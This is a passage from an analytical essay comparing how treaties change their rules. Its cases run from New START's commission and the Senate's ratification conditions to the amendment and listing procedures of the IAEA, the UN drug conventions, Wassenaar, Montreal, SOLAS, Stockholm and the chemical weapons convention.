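The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two thirds. The final resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contains conditions that bind the president, understandings that go into the US instrument of ratification, and declarations of the Senate's intent. Several of these provisions apply to the commission.

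If the commission was going to consider additional measures or a new kind of strategic arm, Condition 8 required the president to consult the chairman and the senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before the meeting. They were to discuss whether the proposal would amount to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent.

The understandings settled some classifications in advance:

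- Any further limit on missile defences, including one agreed in the commission, would require an amendment and the Senate's consent.
- The same applied to a ban on deploying long-range non-nuclear weapons, or a limit on developing and testing them.
- If either side built missiles that launch from railway cars, the commission would work out how the treaty's detailed rules applied to them. If the result differed significantly from the existing rights and duties for mobile launchers, it would count as an amendment.

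The first of these answered Hadley's objection. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Senator Jon Kyl had also proposed an amendment on the commission's jurisdiction over global strike weapons. The resolution did not change the commission's jurisdiction, but it required an amendment to the treaty for any limit on long-range non-nuclear weapons. Because the understandings were part of the instrument of ratification, Russia knew about them before the treaty took effect.

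The Senate also said in a declaration that any agreement modifying or reinterpreting the treaty's obligations "in any material way" should come to it for consent. Another declaration asked for at least four briefings a year on compliance, notice of issues the United States planned to raise in the commission, and a report within 30 days on issues it had raised.

In Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, which discussed the committee's earlier draft, the law professor Jack Goldsmith called such restrictions on the president "extraordinary" and was surprised that the White House had accepted them. They were less strict than that suggests, since Condition 8 required the president to consult two senators but not to obtain their agreement. It also mentioned additional measures and new kinds of arms, but not changes to the Protocol under Article XV(2), which the commission cited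 as its authority for its last three published agreements. This omission may not have mattered in practice, because the US government, in its analysis, treats Protocol changes as a way of carrying out additional measures. A drafter could close the gap by requiring consultation before any binding decision.

The Senate's understandings were probably the more valuable protection. Senators and the president might disagree about whether a proposal is substantive, but nobody could plausibly call a new limit on missile defences technical after the Senate had ruled it out in writing.

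### Deadlock

Ford himself thought history gave more reason to fear paralysis in a commission than collusion. His main example was a large radar that the Soviet Union built far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence. The treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space, and the Soviet government claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was one of them.

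American delegates raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission throughout the 1980s. The Soviet side denied any violation and insisted that the commission was the only proper place to discuss it. In 1988 the United States warned that it might have to declare a material breach, which could have given it grounds to end the treaty, but it never declared one. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989 and admitted that it had broken the treaty. Ford doubts that the treaty had much to do with this, because Soviet policy was changing so quickly by then.

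In Ford's view, the commission helped the Soviet Union avoid responsibility, because there was always a case for one more round of talks. He is right that it failed to resolve the dispute for years, but it is less clear that the United States would have done better without it. The Americans could have declared a breach at any time but held back for political reasons. The exception for space-tracking radars was also partly to blame, because it depended on a radar's purpose, which a government could misstate and outsiders could not easily check. A rule based only on location and direction would have been harder to evade.

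Krasnoyarsk was also a dispute about compliance. Deadlock has different effects when the question is whether to change the rules. Failure to agree on a new deadline for telemetry talks does little harm, because the old deadline continues. But if two governments cannot agree on whether a treaty covers a new weapon, the result depends on what the text provides in the meantime. On the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, neither side could deploy a laser defence until both agreed to amend the treaty, so deadlock preserved the ban. New START had no comparable rule for new kinds of strategic arms, so deadlock favoured whichever side was building them.

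A party can also stop a commission from working by staying away. New START's Protocol required a session whenever either side asked for one, but Russia called off a session due to open in Cairo in November 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty the following February.

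## Lists changed by a governing body, and emergency changes

A two-party commission cannot act if one party stays away. A treaty with many parties can avoid this by letting a governing body change a list by vote. The new list binds every party, including those that voted against it and those without a seat on the body.

### The Board's power over the nuclear annexes

The IAEA's Board of Governors has this power over the annexes to the agency's additional protocols. In an additional protocol, a state agrees to give IAEA inspectors more information and access than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. The protocols follow a model that the Board approved in May 1997. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges, and a state must declare the scale of these activities at each location every year. Annex II lists equipment and materials for nuclear use, and a state must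 report its exports of them every quarter.

Article 16(b) of the Model Additional Protocol (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) allows the Board to amend either list "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts". The change takes effect four months later, with no ratification and no opt-out. It applies to every protocol at once because, as *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) explains, the drafters wanted to keep states' reporting duties from diverging. According to the paper, about 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and three quarters of them also have an additional protocol. The Board has 35 seats, so a change would bind about 100 states that had no vote on it.

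The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives each member of the Board of Governors one vote and requires a simple majority for most decisions. If all 35 members vote, 18 can change an annex. Fewer may be enough, because the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* set the quorum at two thirds and do not count abstentions as votes. The Board can also decide by simple majority to require a two-thirds vote on a category of questions in future. Reconsidering an adopted proposal within four months takes a two-thirds vote. An annex change takes effect at the end of the same four months, so a simple majority could not stop it in time.

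### A fast procedure that nobody has used

In the 26 years to 2023, nobody formally proposed a change to either annex. In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Goodman and Stern (2023) trace the procedure to negotiations in 1996. Most states agreed that the lists would need updating, but some wanted changes to need approval by the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, or by each state with a protocol. Others feared that this would be too slow. As a compromise, Belgium proposed an expert group open to every member state. The negotiators rejected a proposal to let IAEA staff choose the experts, so governments send their own.

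The working group is to follow "the established practice of the Board", which effectively means consensus. One government's expert could therefore prevent an agreed recommendation, even though the Board itself needs only 18 votes. Goodman and Stern think the group could also send the Board a set of options and let it choose by vote.

The promise of easy amendment helped negotiators reach the original agreement. They disagreed about whether to list the production of tritium, which some of them considered a key component of nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the items on which everyone agreed and adding others later by the simplified procedure. A quarter of a century later, tritium was still not on the list. A state that gives up a demand because it can raise it again later should ask who will have to start the amendment process.

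Meanwhile, the technology has changed. Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, describes a study of 38 technologies that the annexes omit, with 12 detailed cases. One omitted technology is the electrorefiner, which is used in some newer methods of reprocessing spent fuel. The annexes may also list too much. For example, experts might decide to drop nuclear-grade graphite because it has become much easier to obtain.

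The slow pace is not typical of nuclear lists. Annex II began as a copy of the export list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of supplier countries. According to Sevini and colleagues, that list was then in its second revision and had reached its fourteenth by 2019, with ten new entries. The suppliers decide by consensus, which is harder to reach than a majority of the Board, but their list is not legally binding and they already control exports of this kind. The voting rule evidently matters less than whether states want the change.

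In 1993 the Board set up a voluntary scheme for reporting nuclear exports. It amended the scheme's list itself in 1994 and 1996, both times on a proposal from the IAEA's staff. It has not changed that list since the binding list replaced it in practice.

The only serious attempt to revise the annexes failed. In 2006 the staff suggested a review to Committee 25, which the Board had created to strengthen safeguards, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew blames a process that was political from the start, and warns that invoking Article 16(b) will become more political the longer it goes unused. Sevini and colleagues add that the staff and the member states would each prefer the other to begin. Sevini and colleagues recommend starting with informal technical talks among a few countries and setting up the formal group only when support is wide.

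### How the drug commission votes

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 states elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, can add drugs to the schedules of two UN drug conventions or remove them. States use this procedure almost every year. The Single Convention of 1961 covers mainly opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances such as stimulants and hallucinogens.

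Any party, or the World Health Organization (WHO), can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO's expert committee then assesses how likely people are to abuse the drug and how much harm it does. Under the 1961 convention, the commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation. Under the 1971 convention, it has more freedom because it may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, although WHO's assessment is final on medical and scientific matters.

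The required majorities also differ. The 1961 convention requires more than half of the votes cast, while the 1971 convention requires two thirds of the commission's members, or 36 votes. In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, which is for especially dangerous drugs. Under the 1971 rule, the proposal would have fallen nine votes short.

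A party that disagrees can ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the council may confirm, alter or reverse it. The decision stays in effect during the review, whereas an objection under the chemical weapons procedure suspends the change.

| | IAEA annexes | 1961 drug convention | 1971 drug convention | Wassenaar Arrangement (export controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of 35 | Commission of 53 | Commission of 53 | All 42 participating states |
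| Votes needed | Majority of those voting | Majority of those voting | Two thirds of all members | Consensus |
| When a change takes effect | Four months after adoption | When a party receives notice | 180 days after notice | When each state changes its own rules |
| Review on request | None in Article 16 | Economic and Social Council, within 90 days | Economic and Social Council, within 180 days | None |

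### Keeping up with synthetic drugs

In March 2026 the drug commission added two nitazenes, which are potent synthetic opioids, to the 1961 convention. It also added to the 1971 convention a substance that, according to WHO, sellers spray onto herbal products and put into vaping liquids. According to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), the Secretary-General notified governments of all three decisions on 29 May. The controls on the nitazenes began that day, and those on the third substance began 180 days later, on 25 November.

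WHO's experts usually meet in October, so the nitazenes took about seven months from expert review to control and the other drug about thirteen. The Novichok agents took twenty months from proposal to the listing's taking effect. Some of the delay in controlling drugs is still avoidable. The commission's session ended on 13 March, but the notice went out eleven weeks later. When a drug is killing people, this administrative delay matters more than whether the vote requires a simple or a two-thirds majority.

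Even when each drug is listed quickly, a chemist can slightly alter a controlled molecule and sell the result. The UN drugs office, UNODC, has recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances, while the commission listed three in 2026. The gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because many of the substances disappear from the market quickly and earlier sessions had already listed others. But new drugs from the same families keep appearing. According to UNODC, the expert committee's agenda for October 2026 includes another nitazene, etomethazene, only months after the latest two nitazenes came under control. If WHO recommends listing it, the commission can vote in March 2027.

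### Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its lists are very detailed and have to follow technology closely. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the participating states agree on the lists by consensus and that the lists are politically but not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own law.

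One entry shows how consensus can delay a correction as well as an addition. In December 2013 the participating states added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. They wanted to limit repressive governments' purchases of spying tools. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

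The European Union added the entry to its own list at the end of 2014. When the United States published a draft rule in May 2015, security researchers protested that it would also hamper defensive work, since a researcher reporting a flaw to a foreign company may have to send it the same knowledge an attacker would want. The US government dropped the draft and renegotiated the entry with its partners. By December 2017 they had narrowed the wording on operating such software and exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States applied the revised controls from March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

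The delay in correcting the list did less damage than it could have because the list was not binding and the United States could wait. A binding list with the same mistake would have restricted American researchers until every other participant agreed to fix it. If drafters make it easy to add entries, they should make it just as easy to narrow them.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the main problem has been additions being blocked. According to SIPRI, a Russian veto kept the participants from agreeing on several additions, although they still made incremental updates. Even without a veto, adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

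Governments have responded by acting outside the consensus. In early 2024 France imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors, and the United Kingdom followed in March with similar ones. SIPRI reports that states had discussed controls on quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing in the Wassenaar Arrangement before adopting them as national and EU controls. The forum therefore helped them coordinate, even though it could not adopt the controls itself.

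National lists can leave gaps, because a buyer can turn to a country that has not copied them. The European Union partly addresses this by having member states send their national lists to the European Commission, which publishes them. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest compilation, from July 2026. Once a list is published, other members may require licences for the same items, but they do not have to, so uniformity depends on each government's choice.

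The Wassenaar Arrangement continues to operate in 2026, with South Korea chairing its plenary, the meeting of all participants. Its official statement on the previous plenary mentions briefings for outside countries on recent changes to the lists. But the arrangement cannot overrule a participant that keeps objecting. Russia bargained under the chemical weapons treaty, where it faced a possible two-thirds vote, but it has little reason to bargain in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where it faces no vote. The two cases also differ in subject and timing, since Russia made its bargain over nerve agents before 2022, but the difference in rules probably explains part of the difference in results.

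### Emergency changes

An emergency change takes effect before the usual assessment is complete and lapses unless the governing body confirms it. The drug conventions and the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas each have part of this design.

Article 3 of the 1961 drug convention allows provisional control after a party or WHO gives notice of a substance that is on neither of the two main schedules. While WHO is still assessing the substance, and before any finding that it is dangerous, the drug commission may order all parties by simple majority to apply the controls of Schedule I. Under the 1971 convention, the commission has no such power, and each party need only consider applying controls provisionally.

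The weakness of provisional control is that it lasts until the commission decides on WHO's recommendation, and the convention sets no deadline for that decision. If the assessment stalled, a temporary measure could continue for years. The review procedure may not help, because it covers decisions "amending any of the Schedules", and a provisional order does not amend them.

The high-seas agreement is stricter about when emergency measures can begin and when they end. Article 24, in the Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), allows them when a natural event or a human-caused disaster has caused, or is likely to cause, serious or irreversible harm to marine life beyond national waters. The article applies only if the harm cannot be managed in time under the agreement's other articles or by other responsible bodies. A party or the agreement's scientific body can propose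 a measure, and the conference of the parties adopts it, between regular meetings if necessary.

The conference must reconsider each emergency measure at its next meeting. The measure lasts at most two years, and ends sooner if the conference replaces it with a permanent one. Emergency measures can bring an area under new rules as quickly as adding a chemical to a list can bring that chemical under them, without amending the agreement's text.

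It is less clear how quickly emergency measures would take effect. Under Article 23, decisions in this part of the agreement enter into force 120 days after the meeting at which the parties make them. Read literally, this applies to emergency measures too, so a measure adopted in response to an oil spill would not take effect for about four months. The article also does not explain how to count the days if the parties decide between meetings. The agreement has been in force only since 17 January 2026, so practice has not yet settled the point.

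When an emergency measure expires automatically, deadlock benefits the parties that oppose it. If the conference cannot reach consensus, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt a permanent measure. With 120 parties voting, 31 opponents could block it and wait for the emergency measure to lapse. Expiry protects states from a hasty decision that nobody would renew, but it also gives a minority a reason to delay. If negotiators worry more about leaving a danger uncontrolled than about extending a mistaken measure, they could allow one renewal by a smaller majority.

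### Who makes the political choice

One objection to delegated lists is that governments can pass off political choices as expert findings. The treatment of coca leaf gives this objection some support. Coca leaf has been in Schedule I of the 1961 convention from the start, although people in the Andes have chewed it for centuries. Bolivia asked for a review, but WHO recommended no change, so the commission did not need to vote, as WHO notes. The convention's criteria count against a substance that people can convert into a controlled drug, as they can with coca leaf and cocaine. Governments did not have to say on the record whether that risk outweighs a traditional use, which is partly a question of values.

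The politics are easier to see when WHO does recommend a change. Governments send written comments before the session, and the commission takes the recommendations one at a time, as a United Nations transcript from March 2026 shows. EU governments agree on a common position beforehand, as they did for that session in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). Singapore reaffirmed the commission's authority over scheduling at the same session, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). The narrow vote on cannabis also showed that governments, not WHO, made the decision.

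The commission has become more openly divided in its other work. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, reports that the commission put every resolution to a vote for the second year in a row. Resolutions state policy and do not change the schedules. But if the same divisions spread to scheduling, the 36 votes that the 1971 convention requires could become hard to get.

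A right of review answers part of the objection, since an outvoted government can make a second political body defend the choice. It does little in the coca leaf case, because the commission took no decision to amend a schedule, so there was nothing to review. A better rule would let the governing body vote on an expert recommendation to leave a list unchanged, at least when a party asks for a vote. The 1971 convention also helps by leaving the science to WHO and making governments responsible for the other considerations.

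Expiry dates go further than review because they force governments to decide again even if nobody appeals. They suit emergency measures better than permanent lists. If every entry on the drug schedules lapsed after two years, the commission would spend most of its time renewing controls that nobody disputes.

Neither safeguard would have helped with the nuclear annexes, where governments appoint the experts and sit on the Board but have not used their power. A fixed schedule of reviews, say every five years, would address that problem more directly. Mayhew also recommends regular reviews, which need not end in change. If the working group met on schedule, no state would have to take the political step of requesting a meeting.

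## Majority decisions and opt-outs in the ozone, shipping and pollutants treaties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has the regular reviews that the nuclear annexes lack. Its parties must assess their control measures at least every four years, and they can tighten a limit by a vote that binds all of them. Adding a substance takes longer because states must ratify the change, which binds only those that do.

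### Tighter limits and new substances

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, changing the amount or timing of the controls on a listed substance is an adjustment. Adding a substance to the lists, removing one, or deciding which controls will apply to a new substance is an amendment.

This test depends on how a change would affect a party's obligations and has little to do with whether the change is technical. The original protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their output of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to turn that cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Both changes would have been substantive under New START's test. But a government that joined the protocol at least knew which of its industries were exposed, because an adjustment can make the limits on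 those industries much stricter but cannot add an industry that the treaty does not already cover.

The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as the votes in favour include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party and takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it, unless the parties choose another date. Parties cannot object or opt out afterwards, so an outvoted state must comply or withdraw from the treaty.

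The double majority protects industrialised countries more than developing ones. Suppose all 198 parties vote, 150 of them developing countries. The developing countries could supply the required two thirds, 132 votes, on their own, but they would also need 25 of the 48 industrialised countries. The matching requirement for a majority of developing countries adds nothing in this case, because even with all 48 industrialised countries in favour, a proposal would need 84 developing countries to reach 132, and 76 are already a majority. Any 24 industrialised countries could therefore block an adjustment, while developing countries would have to rely on the two-thirds rule.

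An earlier version of the voting rule, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This gave the largest users a veto, which made some sense at first, because a limit they rejected would have achieved little. But the rule also rewarded delay. If five countries each use 20 tonnes and four cut their use to 4 tonnes each, the fifth accounts for 20 of the remaining 36 tonnes and can block any further cut. Drafters should avoid rules that give a party more power to block cuts when it reduces its own use more slowly than others.

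The words "adjustments and reductions" in the current text leave some doubt about whether the parties could also use an adjustment to raise a limit. Drafters who want a quick procedure only for tightening limits should say so. The doubt matters less in the ozone treaty because any party may take stricter measures than the protocol requires, so a looser limit would not force anyone to pollute more.

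### Ten months and ten years

The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, these bound all parties and took effect on 22 September 1993. No state had to ratify them, but the effect of such decisions in national law is a separate question, which American judges later faced over other ozone decisions.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in much cooling equipment. It entered into force in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The 22 that had not include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya.

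The slower procedure seems to have done less damage than those dates suggest. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). There was also a good reason to require ratification, because HFCs warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer. The amendment therefore gave an ozone treaty a second purpose, which governments could reasonably want their legislatures to consider.

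### Silence as acceptance at sea

According to UNEP, a party to the ozone convention has six months to refuse a change to the convention's own annexes, and the change then binds every party that has not refused. Shipping treaties use a similar procedure far more often.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted amendments to the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) in six different years between 1966 and 1973. IMO's *Conventions* records that none of them received enough acceptances to enter into force. Amendments to such early conventions usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, often more states than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that incorporated all the stalled amendments and made future ones easier.

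i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the new procedure, in Article VIII. Two thirds of the governments present and voting in the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can adopt a change, provided that at least a third of all the parties attend. For most of the annex, governments then have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the committee sets one. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for everyone except the objectors.

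With 150 parties, 51 would have to object to stop a change. The tonnage rule could let far fewer stop it, because a handful of countries register most of the world's ships. Like the old ozone rule, it gives a veto to the states with the most to regulate. But complying does not reduce a state's tonnage, so the rule does not favour states that delay.

This procedure does not apply to the convention's articles or to Chapter I of its annex. Chapter I covers surveys, certificates and the inspection of ships in port. Two thirds of the parties must expressly accept a change to these provisions, and the change binds only the states that accept it. The chemical weapons treaty later gave similar protection to its rules on challenge inspections.

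| Type of change | How states accept it after adoption | Can an unwilling state keep the old text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone: adjustment | No further step | No |
| Ozone: amendment | Each state ratifies | Yes |
| SOLAS: most of the annex | Silence, unless more than a third of parties or half of world tonnage objects | Yes, by objecting |
| SOLAS: articles and Chapter I | Two thirds of parties accept expressly | Yes |

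Changes made by tacit acceptance usually enter into force in 18 to 24 months, according to the IMO. A change adopted on 22 May 2014 took effect on 1 January 2016, according to the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020). But changes adopted in May 2016 and June 2017 did not take effect until January 2020. The IMO groups most SOLAS changes into four-year cycles so that shipbuilders and owners do not face new rules every few months. The latest changes, adopted in May 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2028, according to the *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

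The survey of 691 environmental treaties counts 58 amendments to the 1974 convention and 115 to its codes and other mandatory instruments. The committee has since adopted more, including amendments in June 2025 on how pilots board and leave ships (described in DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*) and the changes of May 2026.

The two SOLAS conventions are better evidence that procedure matters than averages across unrelated treaties, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same while the rule changed. The IMO's founding convention provides another comparison, because two thirds of the members must still accept any amendment to it. A 1991 amendment, which gave the committee on port formalities a permanent place in the convention, did not enter into force until December 2008, according to i-law. Another, from 1993, took nine years. Governments had less reason to hurry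 over these changes than over a safety rule, but few can have objected strongly to the committee. Most of the delay was probably due to inattention, and under tacit acceptance, governments that failed to respond would have counted as consenting.

### How many objections are too many

Even when a treaty treats silence as consent, amendments can be slow if a single objection can block them. The Council of Europe's *Tacit acceptance / Opting out clauses* (2017) describes a 1998 protocol on cross-border television that was to take effect after two years unless a state objected. France objected, and the protocol entered into force only in March 2002, after France had accepted it. Under the SOLAS rule, the protocol would have taken effect on time for the other parties.

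The Council of Europe uses a rule close to that of SOLAS for the technical appendices to several of its treaties. A change takes effect for every party that has not objected, unless a third of the parties object. Member states were warier of extending tacit acceptance to whole agreements. In 1988, a committee of legal experts considered adding such clauses to the council's model treaty text, but some governments opposed the idea, and the model text never included them. Silence is a weak form of consent, so tacit acceptance is safest when the change is routine or a state can still opt out of it.

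Under SOLAS, a state can object to a change, but if the change takes effect anyway, other parties no longer have to honour the safety certificates of that state's ships on the matter in question. A port could then insist on checking the ship for itself. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allows, and its certificates remain valid. Changes to a ship's structure also normally apply only to new ships. These concessions address practical worries that might otherwise lead a government to object.

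### Deadlock before tacit acceptance begins

Tacit acceptance begins only after states have adopted a change, so it does not help when disagreement blocks adoption. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that combined a fuel standard with a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

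On 4 December 2026 the IMO's environment committee finished another session without a vote on the framework. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that governments will negotiate a new text next April. Under the current outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. His concern is reasonable, because states that lost a vote on a carbon price would still have to help run it.

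States also disagree about where the framework belongs. The plan was to put it in Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. Several delegations now argue that mandatory payments do not belong in that annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If that view prevailed, supporters might need a new instrument that each state would have to ratify. Opponents of a change have an interest in assigning it to the harder procedure, and supporters have an interest in calling it technical.

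### Different lists for different states

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It began with 12 substances, and the parties add others by changing its annexes. A state can opt out of an addition within a year. When it joins, it can also declare that it will be bound only by additions it ratifies. Australia, China and India made this declaration.

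According to the survey, the parties had added 20 substances. Australia had accepted none of them, India eight and China eleven. The treaty therefore covered 12 substances for Australia, 20 for India, 23 for China and 32 for a state that had accepted every addition. A company that trades in these chemicals, or an official who wants to know what a neighbouring country has promised, has to check each country separately.

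The opt-outs were not necessarily a mistake. If every state had held a veto, those that rejected an addition might have blocked it for everyone, and if a majority could have bound them, some might never have joined. Counting acceptances may also overstate the harm, because a government can restrict a chemical under its own law without accepting an international duty to do so, although it can then drop the restriction without breaking the treaty.

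### The arithmetic of split obligations

As the earlier example of six parties showed, opt-outs leave a larger share of pairs of parties on the old text than the share of parties that opt out. In a large treaty, if a fraction *p* of the parties opts out, the new text applies only between parties that both accepted it, or about (1 − *p*)² of all pairs. The old text still applies to the rest, about 1 − (1 − *p*)².

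| Share of parties outside | Share of pairs on the old text |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 11% (Kigali Amendment, November 2026) | 21% |
| 29% | 50% |
| 33% (the most that can object to a SOLAS change without defeating it) | 56% |

A SOLAS change can therefore take effect even if the old rule still applies between most pairs of states. That would be odd for a convention that aims at uniform standards, and the loss of certificate recognition gives states a reason to avoid it.

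Counting pairs of states makes sense when each state owes a duty to every other state individually, as with honouring certificates. For a gas that mixes in the atmosphere, the share of emissions outside the limit matters more. The 22 states outside the Kigali Amendment account for 21 percent of the pairs, but if they used only 3 percent of the world's HFCs, the amendment would still cover 97 percent of use. This reasoning fails if factories move to those states, which is more likely when the limit is strict and the product is easy to ship.

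### When one state outside a limit endangers all

For some dangers, neither pairs nor shares of activity are a good guide. Suppose ten states can develop a technology that could cause a worldwide disaster, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing one over a decade without a limit, or 1 percent with it. If the chances are independent, the overall risk is about 65 percent when no state accepts the limit, 18 percent when one opts out, and 10 percent when all ten accept.

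With these invented figures, one refusal among ten states nearly doubles the remaining risk, although limiting nine states is still far better than limiting none. The example also assumes that the other nine stay in the agreement. If the tenth gains a military or commercial lead, the others have a reason to leave, and the risk could rise back towards 65 percent. By contrast, few governments would leave an agreement on lifeboats because one rival kept using the old kind.

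Opt-outs are tolerable when the state that stays out mainly harms itself, or when the harm to others is roughly proportional to its share of the activity. Many pollution limits and ship standards meet this test, but a ceiling on a weapon or on work that could start a pandemic does not. The Montreal adjustment is a better model for such a ceiling than the Stockholm list, because it requires broad support from both of the groups whose cooperation the treaty needs and then binds everyone. A treaty could also allow states to refuse a change but delay its entry into force until every state capable of the dangerous activity has accepted it. This would avoid a split among those states but give each of them a veto.

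An outvoted state that is bound by a majority decision may withdraw from the agreement. Withdrawal would free it from the old limit as well as the stricter new one, whereas opting out would leave it bound by the old limit. Majority rule is therefore risky when the minority includes a state whose departure would cause the agreement to fail.

### Limits of the comparison with security treaties

The ozone parties pay for much of the compliance they seek from developing countries. Their fund for this may need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries. An outvoted government that receives money and new equipment has less reason to leave. Security treaties have occasionally come with similar help,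 such as US funding to dismantle Soviet weapons in the 1990s, but governments rarely finance active rivals.

Shipping treaties give states a means of pressure that few arms treaties offer, because a ship has to enter foreign ports to earn money. Port officials can inspect it there and refuse to rely on its certificates. A weapons laboratory does not have to leave its own country, and the state that runs it may not need anything from the inspectors.

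States can also phase out ozone-depleting chemicals early without becoming easier to attack, though they may lose some business. By contrast, a country that destroys a weapon before its rivals do may be worse off, even if everyone would gain from a joint ban. It therefore needs more assurance that the others are bound at the same time, and tacit acceptance with opt-outs provides very little.

Majority voting is also harder to justify when the states in the majority know the least, and an outvoted state can always claim to have secret evidence that the majority is wrong. Under the ozone treaty, an adjustment starts from an assessment that all parties can read, and scientists in many countries can measure the gases themselves. In the Novichok case, the governments with the best information had reasons to hide it.

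## Broad definitions and agreed interpretations as substitutes for amendment

A treaty needs amending less often if its basic ban already covers weapons invented after it was written. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, which covers chemicals by their intended use, whether or not they are listed. The lists, called schedules, determine only what states must declare and open to inspectors.

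### How Article II works

Article II(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical as toxic if its chemical effect on the body can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production, so it covers natural poisons and molecules that have not yet been made. It also covers many ordinary medicines at a high enough dose, which makes the exception for permitted purposes important. These purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and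 "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

Because of the condition on types and quantities, a state cannot justify holding a chemical just by declaring a good purpose. A hospital that keeps a few grams of the painkiller fentanyl for surgery meets the condition, but a military depot that holds a tonne, supposedly for the same use, does not. At about 0.1 milligrams a dose, a tonne is enough for ten billion doses, far more than surgery could require.

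The schedules depend on this definition. Under the guidelines for Schedule 1, reproduced by the OPCW (2019), one reason to list a chemical is that someone has developed or used it as a chemical weapon "as defined in Article II". An agent can therefore be an illegal weapon for years before it is listed, as the Novichok agents were. For this reason, Costanzi and Koblentz call the general-purpose criterion a pillar of the treaty's resilience.

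### A biological treaty without a list

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose alone. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the type and the quantity. The treaty has no schedules or thresholds and does not define a biological agent.

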